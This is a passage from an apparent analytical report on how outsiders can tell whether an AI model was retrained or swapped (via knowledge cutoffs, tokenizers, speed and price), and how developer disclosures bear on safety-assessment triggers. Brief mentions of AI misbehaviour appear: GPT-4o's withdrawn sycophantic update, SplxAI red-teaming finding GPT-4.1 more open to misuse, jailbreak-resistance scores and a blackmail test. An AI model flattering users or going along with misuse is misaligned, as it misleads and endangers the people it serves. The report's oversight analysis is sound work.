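For three models trained on a dataset called the Pile, perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. The training data for RedPajama, a later open model, includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, yet its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that recent web crawls still contain many old pages, and that the filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies that differ only slightly. As a result, over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

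The mix of training data also affects the measured cutoff. The Pile includes its Wikipedia copy three times, and a version of the model Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. Two models can therefore have different measured cutoffs even if their newest data is identical.

The later paper *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the perplexity method to five more models. It also tested versions of the open model OLMo 2, whose training data runs to about 2023, on 18 recurring facts, each worded three ways. The answers didn't cleanly match the cutoff, so asking a model a few questions about who currently holds some office is a poor way to date it.

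Post-training can shift a measured cutoff by changing when a model declines to answer. In the tests by Pęzik and colleagues, the last breaks for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash came within a week of each other, although Google's stated cutoffs are seven months apart. Taken alone, the test would suggest that Google hadn't added newer data, contrary to the stated cutoffs. But Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions after its last break, so it may have declined some that it could have answered. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) addresses this problem by testing a model's knowledge separately from its own reports of that knowledge.

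Search tools can make a model's knowledge cutoff look later than it is, since a chatbot that searches the web can answer questions about yesterday. Testers have to switch search off or use the API without tools. Even then, a correct answer about a recent event doesn't always require recent training data. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), a study of when models choose to search, used 200 questions about specific facts from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025. It could not rule out that older text had foreshadowed some of the events.

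System prompts can also mislead testers, because developers can include the current date, a cutoff or recent facts in them. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that the date in a system prompt affects scores even on tests whose questions don't depend on the date. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies prompts meant to make a model answer as if its cutoff were earlier. A developer could therefore change a chatbot's apparent cutoff by rewriting its system prompt, without any training.

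### Newer knowledge on an old base model

Even if the training data really is newer, the developer may have trained an existing base model further on new text, which is called continued pretraining. Suppose Larch pretrained the base model of Larch 4 on 20 trillion tokens. It could move the cutoff by a year by training the same network on another 400 billion tokens of recent text. For a network of fixed size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this would add only about 2% to the computation used for the original pretraining.

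Pęzik and colleagues note that training on new data can impair what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so developers have a reason to avoid updating an existing model this way. A later cutoff is therefore some evidence of a new base model, but not nearly enough on its own.

Developers also add recent data late in training. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), web crawling for Astra ended in May 2026, but other data may be as recent as 6 August, four weeks before release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) dates the model's newest data to July 2026, and the model went on sale on 23 July. Pretraining takes weeks or months, so the July data can hardly have gone through a full pretraining run before release. The newest date in such a summary is therefore not a reliable indicator of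 the base model's age.

These dates also help show whether the developer had time to test the finished model. A developer can't finish training before it has collected all the data. If Opus 5's data includes anything from July, Anthropic had at most about three weeks to test the final version, though it could already have tested earlier checkpoints.

A second version of the EU summary for an existing model could also be good direct evidence of training after release. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that trains a model on additional data must update the summary if its content needs to change, every six months or sooner if the change is significant.

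The summaries are currently too patchy for outsiders to rely on. AIAL, a group that grades them, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it is often unclear which models a summary covers, and that Google uses one document for a whole model family. AIAL's later index, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. In its notes on GPT-5.5, AIAL also says that OpenAI doesn't indicate whether it continues to train the model on new data.

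The last step in the inference, from new pretraining to a large increase in computation, is also unreliable. Google gives August 2024 as the knowledge cutoff for both the 4-billion-weight and 27-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3, although the larger version needs nearly seven times as much computation per training token. A developer may also build a small new base model to save money.

### What a new tokenizer reveals

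A tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. During training, the model learns a set of values for every token in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and the rest of the network adapts to text split that way. If the developer replaces the vocabulary, token 5,012 might change from "tax" to "river", and the learned values would no longer fit. The obvious remedy is to pretrain a new model.

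A developer can change a tokenizer without pretraining a new model by adding a few tokens to the old vocabulary, or by replacing the values for each token and training the existing network until it adapts. A new tokenizer is still stronger evidence of new pretraining than a later cutoff, because a developer who only wants to add recent knowledge doesn't need to change the tokenizer.

Outsiders can usually detect a tokenizer change easily by sending identical texts to the old and new models and comparing the token counts. APIs report these counts because customers pay by the token, and a tokenizer always divides a given text the same way.

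Hidden instructions can also raise the token count, so the tester should use texts of different lengths. If a text of 1,000 tokens now counts as 1,050 and one of 10,000 counts as 10,050, the developer has probably added 50 tokens of instructions. If they instead count as 1,300 and 13,000, the developer has probably changed the tokenizer.

*Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, April 2026) compares token counts for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. One long system prompt came to 7,335 tokens with the new model and 5,039 with the old one, or 1.46 times as many. A 30-page PDF produced only 1.08 times as many. A large image produced three times as many, but only because Opus 4.7 accepts higher resolutions. A small image produced almost the same number with both models. Plain text is therefore the safest material for comparing tokenizers.

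Willison already knew the tokenizer was new because Anthropic had announced it, estimating that it would increase token counts by a factor of up to 1.35. Anthropic also called Opus 4.7 a "direct upgrade" to Opus 4.6, but that phrase is advice to customers about switching and does not establish whether the two share a base model. New pretraining is the most likely explanation for the new tokenizer.

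An unchanged tokenizer is much less informative, since a developer can use the same one for many base models. As far as Willison could tell, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change its tokenizer. Some invented figures show how cutoffs and tokenizers differ as evidence. Suppose half of Larch's updates have a new base model and the two signs appear as often as the first two columns show.

| Sign | Appears with a new base | Appears with an old base | Chance of a new base if it appears | Chance of a new base if it doesn't |
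|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later cutoff | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| New tokenizer | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

With these figures, a new tokenizer would make it almost certain that the base model was new, while an unchanged tokenizer would lower the probability only from 50% to 45%. An unchanged knowledge cutoff would be a fairly good reason to doubt that the base model was new.

### The argument over GPT-5.2

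When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, VentureBeat reported a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025. The cutoff for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 was 30 September 2024. OODA Loop's *GPT 5.2 and useful patterns for building HTML tools* called the change significant. The eleven-month jump was a reason to suspect a new base model, even though the version number had risen by only 0.1.

Other commentators later denied that there was a new base model. In April 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* made the claim in its title without naming a source. *GPT-5.5 Released*, a blog post that promotes a reseller of the model, went further, describing GPT-5.1 to 5.4 as post-trained versions of a single base model. If so, OpenAI had moved the cutoff by eleven months without a new base model.

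OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), published in July, states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and the summary for GPT-5.5 has the same wording. That is hard to reconcile with the unsourced press claim of a single base model, and a disclosure required by law deserves more weight. The statement doesn't quite confirm new pretraining, because OpenAI might not count an unreleased base model as a "prior model". Still, outsiders who inferred a new base model from the knowledge cutoff were probably right about GPT-5.2.

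### Gemini 3.1 Pro

A model can also improve greatly while its cutoff stays the same. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, TechInformed (2026) reported a listed cutoff of January 2025, the same month Google gives for Gemini 3 Pro. Google describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older model's card for the training data. Yet the new model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar logic puzzles, more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score. On APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, it scored 33.5%, up from 18.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

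Some of the gains were in areas that Google's safety framework covers. With the Deep Think setting on, the model averaged 1.27 times the human baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google also found an increase in cyber capability. It ran a full evaluation under the framework and concluded that the model had reached none of the critical levels. This evaluation later became relevant to the dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think.

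The unchanged cutoff was consistent with Google's statement that it built on the earlier model. But an outsider who inferred from it that the update was minor would have been badly wrong. The cutoff may also have been uninformative about the previous generation. Google gave the same January 2025 date for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so if it pretrained a new base model for Gemini 3, it did so without changing the cutoff.

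## Price and speed changes

Price and speed both depend partly on a model's size, so when a model suddenly becomes cheaper or faster, some users suspect that the developer has swapped it for a smaller one. They may be right, but developers also have many ways to make a model cheaper or faster without altering it.

### Why larger models are slower and cost more

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory, and with a single stream of text the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Many large models use only part of their network for any one token, so speed depends on the number of active parameters, the weights used for that token. For one stream, a rough upper bound is

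tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can read data from memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips reads up to 26.8 terabytes per second. If a model has 100 billion active parameters stored at one byte each, the chips read 100 gigabytes per token, so the upper bound is about 268 tokens per second. Doubling the active parameters halves the bound to about 134.

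Real speeds are lower, partly because the chips also exchange data and reread stored information about the conversation so far. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the example of a provider running Llama 3 70B, with two bytes per weight, at 70 tokens per second on this kind of server. The bound in that case is about 191 tokens per second.

The cost per token depends heavily on how many customers share a server, because once the chips have read a set of weights, they can use it for every request in the batch. In the Llama example, the server uses 15% of its capacity. If that means arithmetic capacity, it produces about 8,500 tokens per second in total, enough for some 120 streams. If the server costs $20 an hour, a million tokens then cost about 65 cents. If it handled only one stream, at the full 191 tokens per second, they would cost about $29.

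A provider can sell the same model with slow output at a low price or fast output at a high price. *Inference economics of language models* calculates this trade-off for popular models by searching for the batch size and the division of work among chips that give the fastest output at each cost.

### Other reasons a model gets faster

Speculative decoding lets a model exceed the bound. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips read the large model's weights only once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, then generates one itself. Under the standard checking rule, the output has the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

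If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, and the small model drafts k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With an 80% acceptance rate and four drafted tokens, each pass produces about 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting adds 20% to the time each pass takes, the model runs 2.8 times as fast, and the bound of 268 rises to about 750. The small model drafts more accurately on predictable text such as computer code, so a tester who switches from essays to code may see a speed-up unrelated to any update.

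The table lists the main causes of a large gain in speed.

| Cause | Why it is faster | Effect on capability |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | Fewer bytes to read per token | Usually lower, unless better training makes up for it |
| Quantisation | Fewer bytes per weight | About the same or slightly lower |
| New chips | More bandwidth | None |
| Smaller batches | Fewer requests share the chips | None |
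| Speculative decoding | Several tokens per pass | None with the standard checking rule |
| Lighter load | Less waiting | None |
| Shorter reasoning | Fewer tokens before the answer | Often lower on hard tasks |

These causes make it hard to infer a model's size from its speed. An outsider who measured 134 tokens per second could use the formula to conclude that the model had at most 200 billion active parameters, assuming one byte per weight and a server with eight H100s. With twice the bandwidth and half a byte per weight, the limit would be 800 billion. Speculative decoding could raise it above 2 trillion.

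A smaller, faster replacement is less likely than a larger one to need a new safety assessment, but it can still need one, as OpenAI's clause on distilled models shows.

### Measuring speed over time

An outsider can measure speed by sending the same request many times and recording how long the first token takes and how quickly the rest follow. The wait for the first token includes any queue and often some hidden reasoning, so the speed of the later tokens is better evidence about the model and the server. The tester should also keep the reasoning setting fixed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, produced more tokens per second at low reasoning effort than at medium or high, though the reason was unclear.

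Ordinary fluctuation in response times can be very large. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) reports on hourly calls to the APIs of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Together AI over five days. Response times varied so much that larger models were occasionally faster than smaller ones. For calls to Llama 3.1 70B, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 43% from South Carolina, 106% from Utah and 135% from Wisconsin.

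With a coefficient of variation of 43%, a tester would need about 35 requests before a suspected update and 35 after it for a 20% change in the average to be statistically significant. With 135%, the tester would need about 350 before and 350 after. These figures assume that requests are independent, but slow responses tend to cluster when servers are busy, so the real numbers would be higher. Customers can also pay for faster responses. In a three-day test, OpenAI's priority processing made API responses both faster and steadier.

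Some of the fluctuation follows a daily and weekly cycle. In data on hosted open models, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that activity is lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which ran GPT-4.1 on the same task over five days, found faster responses at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the API. The average results stayed fairly stable.

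Load might still affect capability in some cases. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that the steps providers take to keep response times down can also degrade output. Anthropic denies doing this with Claude, and five days of tests on one OpenAI model can't rule it out elsewhere. A tester should therefore collect at least a week of measurements both before and after a suspected update and compare the same hours and weekdays.

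Response times can also help reveal a reseller that switches between models. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) proposes sending the same request repeatedly within a short period, so that network conditions change little. If half the responses take two seconds and half take six, two models may be answering. These two clusters are a better clue than the coefficient of variation, which would be 50%, unremarkable compared with the Llama calls. The clusters could also come from two data centres running the same model, and the study treats response times only as supporting evidence.

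### What a price includes

Price is easier to observe than speed because the developer publishes it, but it is a less direct sign of what the developer is running. Anything that makes a model cheaper to serve can lower the price. The developer can also lower it by accepting a smaller profit or in response to a competitor, and neither affects what the model can do.

A customer's bill also depends on how many tokens the model uses. In ARC Prize's tests, o3 cost $1.22 per ARC-AGI-2 task at low reasoning effort and $2.52 at medium, at the same price per token. A new tokenizer, like the one in Claude Opus 4.7, can raise the bill without a change in the price per token, so an outsider who watched only the price list would miss the increase.

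A higher price or slower answers may be more useful signs when looking for a missed safety assessment, because either can result from a larger model or longer reasoning. According to *o3 turns pro*, OpenAI charged roughly ten times as much for o3-pro as for o3 because o3-pro used far more computation on each problem.

### The o3 price cut

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3, then its best reasoning model, by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI was about to release o3-pro, and a user in the forum thread *OpenAI dropped price of o3* wondered whether the cheaper o3 was really something like o3-mini, with the old o3 now sold as the Pro model.

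OpenAI said it had optimised the software that served o3 and customers were getting the "same exact model". Willison quotes Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as saying that the company had not quantised the model and that the weights were the same. Sanders added that a changed model would get a new name in the API, except under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest.

Competition may also explain the size of the cut. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts o3 model prices by 80% and launches o3-pro today* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had been much cheaper at similar performance. The *o3* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines input and output prices by assuming three input tokens for every output token. On that basis, the prices that Willison (2025) listed that day show o3 falling from $17.50 to $3.50 per million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $3.44 on the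 same basis for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. OpenAI had nearly matched Google's price, which it could have done by accepting a lower margin or by reducing its costs.

ARC Prize had tested the dated snapshot o3-2025-04-16 before the 80% price cut, so it could check the suspicion that OpenAI had swapped the model. It retested the model and "observed no difference in performance", according to *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*. The article cites this as confirmation that OpenAI had not swapped the model, but doesn't give the new scores.

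The April results show how much such a retest could establish. On 100 tasks from ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzle benchmark, the two models scored as follows.

| Reasoning effort | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 41% | 21% |
| Medium | 53% | 42% |

If ARC Prize repeated this test and compared only the total scores, a drop of up to about 14 points at medium effort could have been due to chance. A switch to o4-mini, which would have lowered the score by 11 points at that setting, might therefore have gone unnoticed. At low effort the gap between the two models was 20 points, so the test would probably have revealed a switch. Comparing the results task by task would have reduced the margin of error. ARC-AGI-2 would have been little help, because o3 scored under 3% on it and its score could hardly have dropped.

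The retest is therefore good evidence against a much weaker replacement, but poor evidence against quantisation, which might lower the score by only a point or two. The statistical tests for changed answers would have been better at detecting such a small difference. Sanders's denial covers quantisation, but outsiders can't verify it. This uncertainty matters little for a safety assessment because quantisation doesn't normally add capabilities.

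The price cut still affected what people could do with o3, because a user with a fixed budget could now run five times as many attempts at a task. If o3 used the same number of tokens as in April, an ARC-AGI-2 task at medium effort would have cost about 50 cents instead of $2.52.

### When the model really was different

The suspicion that OpenAI had switched models would have been correct for o3 a few months earlier. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a version now known as o3-preview, which scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with limited computation and 88% when the testers lifted the limits. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize measured 53% at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model and did not offer the preview's level of test-time compute.

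Customers never had a price list for the o3 preview, but using less computation per answer makes a model cheaper and usually faster to run. The drop in the score doesn't show how much of the difference came from computation and how much from the new model. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but didn't train the released o3 directly on it. It also tuned the released version for chat and other products.

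A developer can also change a model without changing its price. After OpenAI released a new GPT-4o snapshot in November 2024, Artificial Analysis measured materially lower scores than for the August snapshot and concluded that the new model was probably smaller. In a statement quoted in *ChatGPT's latest model may be a regression in performance*, it noted that OpenAI had not cut the price and advised developers to test carefully before moving from the August version. The advice was sound whatever caused the lower scores, but the conclusion about size was less certain, because post-training can lower scores on some tests without making the model smaller.

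## What developers say about an update

A developer knows what it changed in an update and sometimes discloses it, while outsiders can only guess from the model's speed and price. The developer's statements are also usually the only public evidence that it carried out a safety assessment. Some statements commit the company much more than others, and companies have reasons to describe the same update as large in one place and small in another.

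### From system cards to staff posts

A statement commits a company if someone could prove it false and the company couldn't easily disown it. System cards best meet that standard, along with the shorter addenda that some companies publish for minor releases. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied published a new version's safety results alongside an older version's, which is the comparison an outsider needs. Many other cards include less safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found technical categories in over 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

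A detailed system card can show that an update matters more than it seems to from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, so OpenAI treated it as having High capability. An outsider would have called the update minor after seeing only that the model matched GPT-5.2-Codex on professional hacking challenges and scored 90%, up from 87%, on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. The new classification may therefore have depended partly on a three-point gain over 34 tasks, which could easily be chance.

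Many cards state which model the new one derives from. This statement has the same formal standing as the rest of the card, but it is often worded too loosely to be proved false. Google's description of Gemini 3.1 Pro as based on Gemini 3 Pro is fairly definite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes that model as built on "an update to our foundational reasoning model", which could mean new pretraining or another round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning of GPT-5.2. That describes the model's abilities, which OpenAI could have produced by mixing two sets of training data, training one model to imitate two others, or starting from a new base model. Readers learn nothing about safety testing from these statements, although a company may cite the older model's card instead of repeating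 its contents.

Release notes are usually more precise about dates and components, but they are short. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company updated the system prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. A reader can't tell from the entry whether OpenAI retested anything.

A spokesperson's reply can supply information missing from documents, as when Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Such replies rarely cover training. They also commit the company less than a card does, since they are usually brief and the company can correct them later, as Google did with a statement about Gemini 3 Deep Think. Spokespeople may also answer a factual question by citing a policy, as OpenAI's did when asked about GPT-4.1.

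Posts by individual employees commit the company least, but some are unusually specific, such as Ted Sanders's denial that OpenAI had quantised o3. Another statement, apparently from an OpenAI employee, appears on Mowshowitz's newsletter. According to it, every model in the API has fixed weights and OpenAI never silently updates one, apart from chatgpt-latest. A researcher would find that more useful than most release notes, but can't tell who wrote it or whether it still holds. Other posts don't help a researcher. For example, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* quotes Michelle Pokrass, a research lead at OpenAI, explaining that the company added the model because users wanted it.

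### Claude Opus 4.1 and the trigger

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, when version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was in force. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) stated that the model met neither of the policy's conditions for a comprehensive assessment (four times the effective compute of Claude Opus 4, or six months of accumulated improvements), so the policy did not require new evaluations. This statement is very clear to an outsider because it identifies the rule, the baseline and the result.

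Outsiders can check the time condition fairly well. Anthropic had published the Claude 4 system card in May, so six months had almost certainly not passed. They can't check the compute condition, because Anthropic didn't publish the multiple of effective compute, which might have been 1.2 or 3.8.

Anthropic did publish the results of its automated tests:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
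| Hacking challenges solved, of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Hard software problems solved, of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Best speed-up of a piece of code | 72.65x | 58.47x |
| Creative biology score | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second virology task score | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Two nearly equal models would produce small gains and losses like these. The results support Anthropic's conclusion, although nobody can convert them into effective compute without the company's own scale. The software result was the closest to its threshold of 50%, or 21 problems.

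Anthropic called this testing voluntary, but one of the two conditions concerns performance on automated tests, so the company needed some of those results to know that the model hadn't met it. "Voluntary" better describes the tests of the model's behaviour. In one of these, an automated auditor held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, and Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

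Anthropic also says in the addendum what it left out of its testing. It ran no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave). It skipped the staff survey and one of its two suites of AI research tasks, and it didn't ask its government partners for new tests before release. It ran one test, of whether the model would resort to blackmail, on versions that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones. A reader who knew only that Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1 could easily have assumed the testing was much more thorough.

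In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning. He wrote that there has to be some threshold, since nobody wants a version 4.0.1 to need a full round of testing, and he welcomed the extra tests. His view seems right. A critic could still argue that a fourfold threshold was too high, but that would be an objection to the policy, which Anthropic had applied openly.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

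OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, advertised major gains in coding and in following instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and GPT-4o scored 33.2%. No other OpenAI model in the post's comparison scored above 49.3%.

AiNews' *Tests Suggest OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI said it had not published a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was not a frontier model. When CyberScoop asked for clarification for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework and a 2023 post. The framework concentrates on releases that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by an existing safeguards report. In the post, OpenAI said it would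 prioritise safety testing only for models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. These statements do not show whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous capabilities.

Most reassessment triggers compare a model with the company's own earlier models, but the one in the 2023 post compares it with the best model from any company. A developer that had fallen behind its rivals could therefore improve its model enormously and still not meet the condition. By that standard, OpenAI was probably right about GPT-4.1. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, a commentary on the launch, reports that the model scored 38.3% on MultiChallenge, a test of following instructions over a long conversation, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.9%. In mathematics, GPT-4.1 was well behind OpenAI's own o3-mini.

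Most people would consider a 21-point gain in coding significant, and it might have met the Preparedness Framework's clause on "unexpectedly significant" increases if OpenAI hadn't expected it.

*GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* found no mention of safety from OpenAI at the launch. It considers the added risk small, given the models already on sale, but notes that greater speed and lower cost can make some kinds of misuse practical for the first time. It also objects to the precedent, since OpenAI could at least have published one sentence confirming that it had run its usual tests.

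A reader's comment under the same piece suggests another reason to think the risk was small. The reader inferred from price and knowledge cutoff that o3, released the same month, was GPT-4.1 with reasoning added. If so, OpenAI had assessed a stronger relative of GPT-4.1, because it did publish a system card for o3. Two months later, OpenAI cut o3's price to exactly what it charged for GPT-4.1. That fits the guess, but competition from Google explains the cut about as well.

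SplxAI, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, then set up GPT-4.1 as a financial adviser and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. According to CyberScoop, SplxAI found that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic or allow intentional misuse. This suggests that customers couldn't rely on GPT-4o's safety results after switching, but it isn't evidence about weapons or serious cyberattacks.

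OpenAI published safety scores for GPT-4.1 when it added the model to ChatGPT in May 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) lists 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers, 0.96 for resisting jailbreaks written by people and 0.23 for resisting jailbreaks from an academic set. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The scores measure how reliably the model refuses and don't cover dangerous capabilities.

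Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made perhaps the fairest criticism. He accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, and thought it better for a company to drop a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. He wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from this commitment.

### How OpenAI reviewed a routine update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. Its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, dealt mainly with what the company would do next. A longer post the same week described in unusual detail how OpenAI reviews small changes. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, welcomes the longer post and recalls having criticised the first as "relatively thin".

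In the longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each involving new post-training. A candidate model goes through several checks before release:

- automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and of personality
- hands-on use by experienced staff
- safety tests, mostly of whether the model helps malicious users, with some on subjects such as suicide
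- a trial with a small number of users

OpenAI runs two further checks on only some models. It tests "potentially frontier" models for the ability to help with severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also has people attack frontier models, and models released with risky new product features, to look for weaknesses. For "big new launches", it describes its safety testing in a system card.

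OpenAI didn't say whether the April update went through either of those further checks. It expected the change to be fairly subtle and didn't proactively announce it, so the update probably didn't go through them. If OpenAI treated the earlier updates the same way, a year of post-training could have accumulated without a new test for dangerous capabilities, which Anthropic's six-month condition was meant to prevent.

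OpenAI completed its review of the update, so skipped tests had little to do with the failure. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The automated results looked good and users in the trial liked the new version. Some staff who tried it felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. An outsider who knew only that the review was complete would have been badly misled about the model.

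Users noticed this update because the change in tone was obvious. They would have been much less likely to notice if the model had become better at finding software flaws, and OpenAI might never have published an account of that change.

OpenAI promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. In its January 2026 note on GPT-5.2 Instant, it announced a new system prompt but listed no limitations. OpenAI might reply that changing the system prompt doesn't count as updating the model.

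### Statements on nine updates

The table compares what developers disclosed about nine updates between April 2025 and September 2026.

| Update | Lineage or training | Safety assessment | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Compared with GPT-4o; origin not stated | Nothing at launch; some refusal scores later | Launch post, April 2025; scores, May 2025 |
| GPT-4o update | New post-training, partly on users' ratings | General review process | Blog post, 2 May 2025, after withdrawal |
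| Claude Opus 4.1 | Updated version of Opus 4 | Trigger not met; automated tests run | Addendum, August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Built on an updated reasoning model | High in biology, below High in cyber | System card, 18 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | New system prompt | Not mentioned | Release note, 22 January 2026 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Combines abilities of two earlier models | Treated as High in biology and cyber | System card, 5 February 2026 |
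| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Based on Gemini 3 Pro | Full evaluation; no critical level reached | Model card, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Upgrade to Opus 4.8 | Not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 | System card, 24 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Repair to image encoding | Customers advised to rerun their own tests | Changelog, September 2026 |

A longer document isn't always more useful for judging whether an update met a trigger. Anthropic stated its own position on Opus 4.1 in a few sentences. OpenAI published far more about GPT-5.3-Codex, including important safety results, but not enough for a reader to tell how it made the model.

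### Why the same update sounds large and small

A company selling a new version has a reason to make the improvement sound large. If a large improvement would require weeks of testing, a published report or stronger safeguards, the company also has a reason to make it sound small when it writes about compliance. It can do both without lying by using a different baseline or measure in each place.

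In the opening summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares the model with two others. It describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, with gains in coding, computer use, long office tasks, mathematics and science. It also says Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model. The first comparison matters to customers who use Opus 4.8, but the second is closer to the one in Anthropic's policy. A critic who quotes only the first therefore hasn't shown that the company owed another risk analysis.

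The same issue had come up with Opus 4.8 two months earlier. Anthropic reported that, without safeguards, the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests but didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

The size of a reported gain depends on how answers are scored as well as on the baseline. In the launch post for GPT-4.1, OpenAI listed scores of 66.3% for the new model and 46.0% for GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. According to a footnote, GPT-4o's score rises to about 54% if a language model, instead of a simple text-matching rule, picks out its final answers. GPT-4.1's score barely changes. With this method, the gain shrinks from 20 points to about 12. OpenAI disclosed this, but anyone who copied the two scores from the table would have overstated the improvement.

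Softer wording can also hide a change in the rules. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that version 3.3 of its policy "revises" the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the system card for Opus 4.8 called the same change a clarification. He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach, because it counts only a model's ability to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts, while the old one also counted other significant help. If he is right, a model could meet the old threshold but not the new one, and a reader who took the change for a clarification would wrongly assume that "below the threshold" meant the same as it had in earlier cards.

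The two incentives don't always conflict. A High rating for hacking ability obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, but it can also be good advertising, because it shows security firms that the model is good at their work.

Statements that hurt the company making them generally deserve more weight. OpenAI gained little by admitting that it had overruled its own testers on GPT-4o, so that account is more credible than a claim that a review went well. A company's boast about a large gain can also count against it if it later describes the update as minor. But advertisements may exaggerate, so a watchdog should check which model and which test a phrase like "major gains" refers to before relying on it.

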